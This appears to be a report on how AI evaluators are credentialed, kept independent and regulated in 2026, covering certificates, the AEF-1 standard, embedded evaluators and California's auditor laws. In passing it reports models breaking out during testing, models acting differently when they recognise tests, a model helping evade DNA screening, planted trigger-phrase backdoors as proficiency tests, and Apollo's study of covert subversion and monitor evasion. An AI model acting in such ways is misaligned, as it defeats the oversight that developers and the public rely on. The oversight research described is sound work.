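The organisers called the 2026 programme a pilot and intended to turn it into a full master's degree the following academic year. They acknowledged that people can do great work without academic credentials but thought a degree would help evaluators influence decisions. ValgrAI invited people on its website to join the next cohort, though nobody had publicly confirmed the master's degree by early December. A degree would bring the field closer to Wilensky's second step, in which training moves into universities.

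### What the certificates examine

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, offers a much shorter course for working engineers and managers, who can rarely spare 20 hours a week for several months. Its *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)* is for testers, data scientists and software developers, as well as project managers and others who want a general understanding. Candidates must already hold the board's basic certificate in software testing. The exam has 40 questions and lasts 60 minutes, with extra time for candidates not taking it in their native language. Passing requires 29 of the 44 points (about 66%).

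The board released a new version in April 2026. The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) allots 19.5 hours of teaching to seven chapters, about a third of it to the basics of machine learning. The rest covers testing the data, the model and the finished system. Testing generative AI, including red teaming, shares a chapter of just over three hours with two other topics.

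The syllabus includes several techniques that would help the housing office's software company. In metamorphic testing, testers who do not know the right answer to a question change the question in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer. A tenant's rights to a repair should not depend on whether the tenant is called Emma or Mohammed, so a tester who does not know housing law can still identify a fault if a chatbot gives the two different advice. Drift testing checks whether performance declines as the world changes. The course also explains why AI testers need statistics and has them explore a language model by hand.

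But candidates may study alone, and the exam draws on the course's learning objectives, which the syllabus separates from its hands-on exercises. A candidate could therefore pass without an examiner seeing them test anything.

The privacy association IAPP certifies people in AI governance, which includes the policies and oversight an organisation needs when it develops or uses AI. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes the credential as evidence of a "fundamental understanding". That would help an official commission an evaluation but would not prepare someone to run one. BABL AI's certification for algorithm auditors comes closer to doing so, because it covers the statistics of testing and includes a project.

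| Credential | Main subject | What candidates do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Diploma from ValgrAI | Methods of evaluating AI, with safety and governance | Module projects and a capstone study |
| BABL AI's auditor certification | Auditing algorithms, including risk and statistics | Course, capstone project and examination |
| IAPP's AI governance certificate | Governing AI in an organisation | Examination |
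| ISTQB's AI testing certificate | Testing software that uses AI | Examination, after a basic certificate |

ISTQB's revision also shows how quickly such certificates become outdated. The first syllabus dates from October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The second removed material on using AI to test other software and added dedicated coverage of generative AI and large language models, according to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*. People who passed the old version keep their certificates without retaking the examination, and candidates could still sit the old English version until April 2027, so an employer who sees "CT-AI" on a CV has to ask which version the applicant took.

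### Whether such tests measure skill

A certificate is useful to clients only if people who pass the exam do the work better than people who fail it. No publicly known study has tested this for any of the four credentials. The closest evidence comes from research on AI literacy, the broader ability to use AI sensibly.

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports on two groups of 13 trainees on a US Navy robotics course, in 2024 and 2025. The course included modules on using AI, in which trainees practised tasks such as finding faults in a system and judging whether its data were good enough. The first group took a published multiple-choice test of AI literacy before and after. One question asked which of four research fields is also part of AI. Some questions had gone out of date, including one that presented irony as a way to tell a person from a machine.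 The researchers dropped 17 questions that they thought were obscure, outdated or off topic, wrote 13 new ones and gave the revised test to the second group.

Trainees got better at practical tasks after the course, but neither version of the literacy test showed this improvement in its overall scores. The scores also did not broadly predict how well people did in a final competition, whose tasks included choosing and labelling training data for a robot.

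One part of that competition was also a multiple-choice test, but it asked about scenarios. In one, a model predicts landing-gear failures, and someone checks its predictions against engineers' reports that often say only "mechanical issue". The trainee has to see that the vague reports could stop the model from learning useful patterns. Scores on this test correlated strongly with scores on some of the other competition tasks, so the multiple-choice format was evidently not the problem with the literacy tests. Those tests mostly asked people to remember or understand facts, while the scenarios asked them to apply and analyse what they knew.

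The study is too small to settle much, because with so few people a strong correlation can arise by chance, particularly when researchers compare several tasks. Bogart and colleagues wrote the scenarios for the competition and proposed them as a literacy test only afterwards, so the test would need to be tried on a new group. The scenarios also covered the same themes as the training, and the trainees were learning to use AI systems rather than to evaluate them.

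Still, the result is a good reason to doubt examinations that mainly test recall. A candidate might correctly define a margin of error but still tell the official, from their scores alone, that model A is better than model B. An examiner could give the candidate the results for each question, a sample of the grader's marks and the source of the questions, and ask what the official can safely conclude. ISTQB sorts its learning objectives into remembering, understanding, applying and analysing, so its examination can go beyond recall, though how far it does so depends on the questions.

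### Blind tests from forensic science

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed a credential, the "Certified Evaluation Professional", which an accredited body would issue. Experienced evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply its methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. They would renew the certificate periodically, as holders of IAPP's privacy certificate do every two years, and could add specialisms for particular sectors or regions.

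Kalkar and colleagues argue that a firm that evaluates AI cannot credibly certify its own evaluators. This principle would bar BABL AI, which both sells audits and certifies auditors, from certifying at least its own staff. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations themselves, among them Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence, so they too would have an interest in how their proposed scheme develops.

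The most distinctive part of the plan is proficiency testing, which forensic laboratories already use. A test provider sends a laboratory material with a known correct result, such as a pair of fingerprints from the same finger, and checks the laboratory's answer against that result. In a blind test, the material arrives as part of an ordinary case and the analyst does not know it is a test. This shows how analysts work on a normal day, when they may be tired or rushed. AI evaluators should find the reasoning familiar, since they worry that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

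A provider could test AI evaluators in a similar way. It might mix answers with known marks into those an evaluator is checking, or send a results file in which some questions appear twice. It might also train a small model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase, and see whether the evaluator discovers the misbehaviour. Kalkar and colleagues want providers to meet the international standard for organisations that run such schemes.

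A blind test of a complete evaluation would be much harder to arrange. A fingerprint examiner may handle many similar cases, but an evaluator of an advanced model spends days or weeks on one project and talks to the developer's staff throughout, so the developer would have to help stage a fake evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues recommend blind tests only "where feasible", which probably means for parts of the work, such as marking answers and reviewing results.

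Forensic tests also depend on someone knowing the right answer. A provider can plant a fault and check whether evaluators find it, but nobody knows in advance whether a new model is safe for teenagers with depression. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because an evaluator may apply a method perfectly even though the method cannot support the conclusion. They suggest copying forensic science's "foundation reviews", in which researchers examine how much evidence supports a method and under what conditions it works. Until such reviews exist, a proficiency test would show whether evaluators can follow current methods, but not whether those methods work.

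The proposal also models its new credential on IAPP's AI governance certificate, which people earn through an examination. That is in tension with its best idea, which is to judge evaluators by their performance. Performance tests would probably cost more, and an organisation short of money might drop them and keep the examination. The criteria and institutions for either do not yet exist, and Britain's skills framework is still unfinished. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to contribute to a fund that would pay for training, proficiency tests and grants to newcomers.

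### Who might be shut out

A credential could exclude the people best placed to notice certain harms. Gender Shades exposed bias in face-analysis software, work that required no certificate. A psychiatrist can recognise a dangerous answer about suicide without knowing how to pair two sets of scores. A tenants' association may know which mistakes by a housing chatbot would get someone evicted.

Even voluntary schemes favour people with time and the right background. The International Programme charged no tuition, but it expected participants to commit 20 hours a week and rejected more than 90% of applicants. ISTQB requires candidates to hold a certificate in ordinary software testing, which makes sense for software testers but not for experts from other fields, such as psychiatrists.

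Kalkar and colleagues worry that the profession could be too narrow. They say the current pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff and contractors. They cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who warn that shared social circles and similar ideas about risk could create a "monoculture". If this group wrote the examination, it might treat its own methods and concerns as the whole subject. For example, it might include many questions about models that help to make weapons but none about whether a blind tenant can use a chatbot.

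Their answer is to build mixed teams. One of them, Gabriella Waters, has proposed that red teams testing for accessibility should include disabled people, disability rights advocates and accessibility experts, and that evaluators should also test systems in homes and workplaces. Kalkar and colleagues would let organisations bring in specialist subcontractors and would require less paperwork from small firms. But they also want an organisation's official recognition to depend on its staff holding current certificates. If every team member needed one, a tenants' adviser would have to qualify as an evaluator or stay outside the team. The adviser could contribute expertise without a certificate if the rule covered only the people responsible for the design, the statistics and the final report.

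The lack of a credential excludes people too, because clients then choose well-known names, as Shea Brown complained. A lecturer or a small nonprofit might gain more from a respected certificate than a large consultancy would. But a certificate would not give academics the access to models, money and engineering support that they usually lack, according to Vals, a company that builds evaluations and offers fellowships to researchers. It could even become another barrier if developers gave access only to certificate holders.

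The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that only certified people may test AI systems or publish what they find. Such a rule would have kept out much of the work that first exposed biased algorithms. The objection is weaker against a voluntary certificate for whoever signs the report, since that person has to know, for example, that a four-point lead on 200 questions may be luck. The housing official could require a certified lead evaluator and still invite the tenants' association to write half the questions.

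## Rules on evaluators' independence, 2025 to 2026

A certified evaluator may know that a four-point lead could be luck but hesitate to say so in a report if the developer decides who tests its next model. Passing an examination cannot remove that worry. In 2025 and 2026 evaluators drew up shared rules on independence, and in the autumn of 2026 several AI companies promised to let outsiders work inside them.

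### Dependence without payment

A fee is the most obvious way for a developer to influence an evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several others. An evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts with one company, hold shares in it, or hope to work there later. Shares are hard to avoid because some qualified people used to work for developers and usually cannot sell their shares until a set period has passed. Studies of financial auditing have found that incentives like these push auditors towards conclusions that suit the client's managers.

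Access can create the same pressure without payment. METR disclosed, as NPR reported, that its work on unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Few outsiders can test unreleased models, so METR would lose much of its influence if developers stopped inviting it. A developer that disliked a report could choose another evaluator next time without giving a reason. Evaluators know this, and one might soften a sentence before anyone asked. Outsiders would find that almost impossible to detect, because the developer would not have had to do anything.

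Friendships also affect evaluators' independence. METR disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. Accusing a company of carelessness is harder when a friend wrote its safety procedures. But a rule against all such ties would leave few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

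The least direct tie between AI companies and evaluators is through donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up or support evaluation organisations. These charities are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme of a philanthropic fund.

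A donor's influence is weaker than a client's, because it depends on the donor caring about the investment and letting it affect the next grant. Bak-Coleman does not show that this has happened. He also expects people to object that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. His argument is mainly about trust. He thinks the public would not consider inspectors of BP and Shell independent if the charities of those companies' investors paid for them. He takes his test from METR's own policy, under which staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

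### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The AEF-1 standard is the evaluators' own attempt to deal with these problems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, released it at the Forum's public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum.

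SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies each part of the standard. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without filters or trained-in refusals, which shows what a criminal might obtain by breaking the safeguards. SecureBio lists the versions it received, and its public report must say if they were not enough. Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for evaluators, so it can require them to disclose inadequate access but cannot oblige a developer to provide anything.

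The same is true of time. An evaluator who gets fewer than 20 business days can still follow the standard by reporting the shortfall.

The rules on publication are stricter. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own interpretation of the results. The developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but it may not cut results because they are unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. These terms give an evaluator considerably more freedom than the published extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which require the company to approve publications.

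The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, though this does not rule out payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing, takes no money from others, and discloses which arrangement applies. It refuses any funding that depends on the result. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the checklist includes questions about shares and jobs.

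SecureBio has added some rules of its own. It keeps part of each test private so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the questions others have seen. It reports only overall scores, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on particular tasks. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so the company cannot quote a favourable sentence out of context.

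Several organisations have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily, and the Forum names SecureBio, METR and Transluce as early examples. Transluce's example is a study of how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note. Adoption by these three is weak evidence that the standard has spread, since SecureBio helped to write it and a Transluce employee chairs the Forum. Adoption by one of the big consultancies would be stronger evidence.

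### Four days, six days and fifteen

SecureBio's disclosures show that practice falls short of 20 days. It had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, the fewest in three recent tests of OpenAI models.

| Model | Testing period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before its release on 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October to 13 November 2026 | 15 |

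The last row counts the weekdays from first access to final report, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, so SecureBio had only the last six of those weekdays to test them. OpenAI released the model four days after receiving the final report.

The extra time was useful. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI provided a new version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request, so ordinary customers would not have received this help. The weakness still mattered because an attacker might get past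 the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on the fifth weekday, so a one-week test might have caught the fault. But the test would have ended before OpenAI supplied the repaired version, and readers would have had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. Even with the longer period, a perfect refusal rate on the same benchmark doesn't prove that the model would refuse similar requests in a different form.

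Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power and thought only legal mandates would change it. Disclosure may shame a developer into giving evaluators more time. OpenAI gave more time after the Astra disclosure, but there is no evidence that the disclosure was the reason.

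### Five gaps in the rules on conflicts

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies five gaps in AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. He also complains that the document runs to about 19 pages, compared with about one page for the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and that its 39 references omit decades of research on such conflicts. The length comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, time and methods. The complaint about the references is more serious, since medicine has long experience of companies influencing research about their own products.

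The first gap is that the checklist asks only whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting job there or is waiting for an offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period; *PNAS*, for example, covers the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three real examples, some stronger than others. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic ahead of the company's planned stock market listing. One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's link for this leads to the disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks. It seems to have done so under the general duty to disclose, since the question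 about simultaneous employment did not cover job talks. Disclosure would not satisfy someone who thinks a person in job talks should not be on the team at all.

In the second example, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist. METR has disclosed personal ties to AI companies in general terms, but readers would not learn from a general statement that a team member had recently worked for a company the team was assessing. This example shows the gap better than the first, although a former employee might just as easily be harsh as lenient.

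The third example is weaker. A co-author of Transluce's mental health study had previously consulted for OpenAI on whether AI could be used to persuade people, and is listed as a contributor in the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models in the study. *PNAS* would expect the co-author to disclose this, since GPT-4o came out only in 2024. But the study compared dozens of models on a different subject, and the co-author had little obvious reason to favour an old model.

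The second gap is that AEF-1 prohibits the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so. A competitor could profit from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work on that ground alone. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He prefers the approach two American heart associations take when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

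The third gap is about relatives, friends and colleagues. AEF-1 addresses shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing it, and argues that no question on the checklist would reveal this. METR's statement about close personal relationships shows that an evaluator can disclose more than the checklist requires, but readers then rely on each evaluator to be frank.

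The fourth gap concerns evaluators' hope of future access, and better wording would not close it. Nearly every evaluator wants the developer to invite it back, so asking about this would produce the same answer each time. To reduce the pressure, developers would have to promise, or a law would have to guarantee, that evaluators will not lose access because of an unfavourable report.

The last gap is that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A list of donors is of limited use to readers who do not know what those donors own. Evaluators could ask their largest donors to declare any holdings in the companies under assessment. Some donors would probably refuse, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford to turn them away.

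No detailed public reply to the second essay was known by 5 December, two days after it appeared. Bak-Coleman has shown that an evaluator could have serious conflicts and still give reassuring answers to the checklist's questions, but not that a conflict changed any published finding, which would be much harder to show. Several of his remedies would take the Forum little work, such as adding "or in the past four years" to one question.

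### Levels of assurance

Some evaluators had already supported stricter rules. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, set out a long-term plan for examining the leading developers. It included mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a "cooling-off period" before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Miles Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and the paper's other contributors include Stosz and several METR staff, though they did not necessarily endorse every part of it. A cooling-off period would close most of Bak-Coleman's first gap, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about how developers work, a serious loss in a field of a few dozen organisations. The heart associations' rule may suit the field better for now, because a former OpenAI employee could explain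 how the company's systems work while somebody else wrote the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted standard terms of engagement, so that developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how banks without such a restriction shopped around for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient one. An honest agency therefore lost business immediately, while the penalty for bad ratings came years later.

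Independence does not help much if the auditor sees only what the company chooses to show. The paper's best-known proposal is therefore a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a finished audit deserves. They differ from the levels of model access that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which describe what an evaluator may use.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all the AI agents it uses internally. At the lower end of the scale, an auditor might test the monitoring software and otherwise accept the developer's description of where it runs. Further up, the auditor would examine logs and interview staff to check that description. At the top, the auditor would also have to rule out that the developer had faked the logs or hidden some of the agents.

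| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken for granted | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |
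| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Research first, then trials, since it is not yet feasible |

Even the best evaluations in January 2026 reached only AAL-1, so they relied a good deal on the developer's honesty. Many were probably below that level. Brundage and colleagues also wanted each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. SecureBio's findings about the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, were partly out of date within two weeks because OpenAI had changed the safeguards.

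The plan would also require auditors to examine a company's computer security, internal use of AI and safety decisions, as well as its models. The paper favours mixed teams, as did the assessors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed, and says auditors could form them by subcontracting or working jointly. To supervise auditors, it proposes a nonprofit body that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model for this body is the American accounting oversight board, which Raji and colleagues also used as a model in 2022.

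### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors cannot examine a company's logs or interview its staff from outside. In September 2026 the leading developers began to promise "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The pledges followed a summer of break-ins by models under test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic found three of these among more than 141,000 test runs.

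The White House accord followed at the end of the month and included a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. It was voluntary, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord left open who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and whom they would report to.

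Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations. Resident inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, and a station's operator cannot choose or remove them. The AI companies did not promise embedded evaluators this independence. A company chooses its own evaluators and writes much of the contract.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture was the first. The objection to it is that Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, and a damaging report could make those tools harder to sell. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions about this, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not mention the possible conflict. In Accenture's favour, a large consultancy with thousands of clients can afford to lose one contract more easily than a small nonprofit can. But its size also brings it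 other business with the company it is assessing, as Arthur Andersen's did at Enron.

When an evaluator works inside a company, the developer may also be able to see which files the evaluator opens and which questions the evaluator puts to a model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that results are hard to trust when evaluators lack privacy from the company. A developer that could follow the work day by day might prepare its defence, or fix one example of a problem, before the evaluator knew how widespread the problem was.

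### The letter of 18 September

On 18 September the Forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories welcomed the companies' pledges and set out five conditions for making them credible:

- Evaluators should be independent. A frontier developer should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any reward depend on their findings.
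- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings after a time-limited check for sensitive information.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue even after such conclusions.
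- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, except where this would expose data belonging to customers or other outsiders.

The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and over 200 by early October, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Rumman Chowdhury and Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades audit. Many others run evaluation organisations that might win the work.

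The letter's first condition is stricter than AEF-1. Accenture's other business with Anthropic probably does not amount to control, so AEF-1 would allow the arrangement as long as Accenture disclosed it. The letter's condition would rule out the arrangement if the other business counts as "significant". The signatories did not define "significant" or name Accenture.

The condition about funding is the hardest to meet. An evaluator's income is not secure if the company it assesses pays it and can decline to renew the contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that such contracts can create a conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". The letter does not specify another source of funding, though proposals for pooled funds and legal mandates already existed.

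### A critical review and three dismissals

Two events in October tested whether companies and evaluators would tolerate candour. On 20 October METR published its review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of July. METR thought this was probably right, but attributed it mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

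The review is evidence that free access has not made METR timid, because in it METR said publicly that a company it depends on had reached a reassuring conclusion without good enough evidence. METR published another assessment of Anthropic about two weeks later, so the criticism did not immediately end the relationship, although the two organisations may have agreed on that work beforehand.

A sceptic could reply that METR still endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion, and that nobody knows what it would have written with nothing to lose. Readers also have to take part of the review on trust. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. As is usual with privileged access, METR learned something it could not have learned from public documents, but outsiders cannot check whether it drew the right conclusion.

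On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CNBC that they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and argued that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI disputed their account and denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

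Outsiders cannot settle this, because they don't know what information the three handled or what OpenAI's rules allowed them to share. A company may have good reason to discipline someone who passes on secrets, even to an evaluator it trusts. But the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder whichever side is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, some of them will tell evaluators less than they know.

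The September letter does not deal with this problem. Its signatories wanted candid conversations with staff and protection from retaliation for evaluators. They did not ask for the same protection for employees, even though an employee can lose a job by being frank, just as an embedded evaluator can lose a contract.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices and gives OpenAI credit for acting without being forced to. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, because OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presents the agreements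 as fulfilling the White House accord, which required less, and does not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

Apollo has published the most detail. It will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess four claims:

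1. Training did not reward such subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, Apollo will see released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. It will also be able to talk to researchers. Few outside evaluators have had this much access. Nobody could check the third claim by testing a finished product.

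The arrangement does well on the September letter's standard of variety, since each of the four assessors has its own focus. Goodfire, for example, will examine models' internal calculations and monitor training runs. It is less clear whether the arrangement meets the letter's standard of independence, because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire and a rival's minority stake may count as ownership.

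Apollo will write two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions. SecureBio's rule is similar, but under this one a reader could see a serious finding with none of the evidence for it.

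Apollo is also restricted in what it may publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff. If an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor during a training run, Apollo may publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, perhaps from the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But if the logs are incomplete and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

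## Laws that license or register evaluators, 2026

OpenAI could set such terms because its agreements with evaluators are private contracts, and American law has so far set very few rules about who is qualified to examine an AI developer. Four states passed laws in 2026 that begin to change this. California will register auditors and give some of them an official title. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme, and Virginia is studying the idea.

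Much of this legislation concerns the "independent verification organisation" (IVO), a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria.

### California's register of auditors

Both of California's laws date from 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must show their registration number in every advertisement for these audits.

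A covered audit checks the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a firm that a developer hired to check its compliance would have to register. The definition would probably not cover SecureBio's tests of a model's biology knowledge, or an academic study like Gender Shades, which nobody commissioned. Researchers should therefore still be able to publish evidence of bias without the state's permission, which removes the most serious objection to limiting a profession to registered members.

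Auditors register by giving the agency their contact details, any certificates they hold, the laws under which they audit and a description of their services of up to 500 words. They also submit their standard procedure, the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. Registration involves no examination, and the agency publishes these submissions with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

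The law makes each firm responsible for ensuring that its audit team collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills. This suits mixed teams, which assessors told Groves and colleagues they preferred, but it lets firms judge their own competence until somebody complains. Anyone can report misconduct. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

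AB 1405 is stricter about jobs than the AEF-1 checklist, which covers only simultaneous employment. Nobody working on a covered audit may seek or negotiate a job with the audited company. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a role at that company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. For covered audits, these rules would close much of the first gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. But an auditor could still join the company the day after finishing the audit, because legislators dropped an earlier 12-month ban.

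Licensed accountants must register, but they meet the law's rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board, not the AI register, investigates complaints against them. Accountants have detailed rules on independence and a body that enforces them, but those rules developed around financial accounts and may barely cover how much an accountant needs to know about AI. Abbott's theory would predict that an established profession entering new territory keeps its own rules, as happened here.

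### A title that nobody has to use

SB 813 gives the same agency the harder job of judging the quality of auditors. By 1 January 2028 it must publish criteria for designating IVOs and an application procedure, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will have to prove their qualifications and name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

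The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine how demanding this is. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also set out how it will suspend or remove an IVO, for example after a lapse in cybersecurity or a misleading application.

The law expressly makes hiring an IVO voluntary. A company that hires one gains a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

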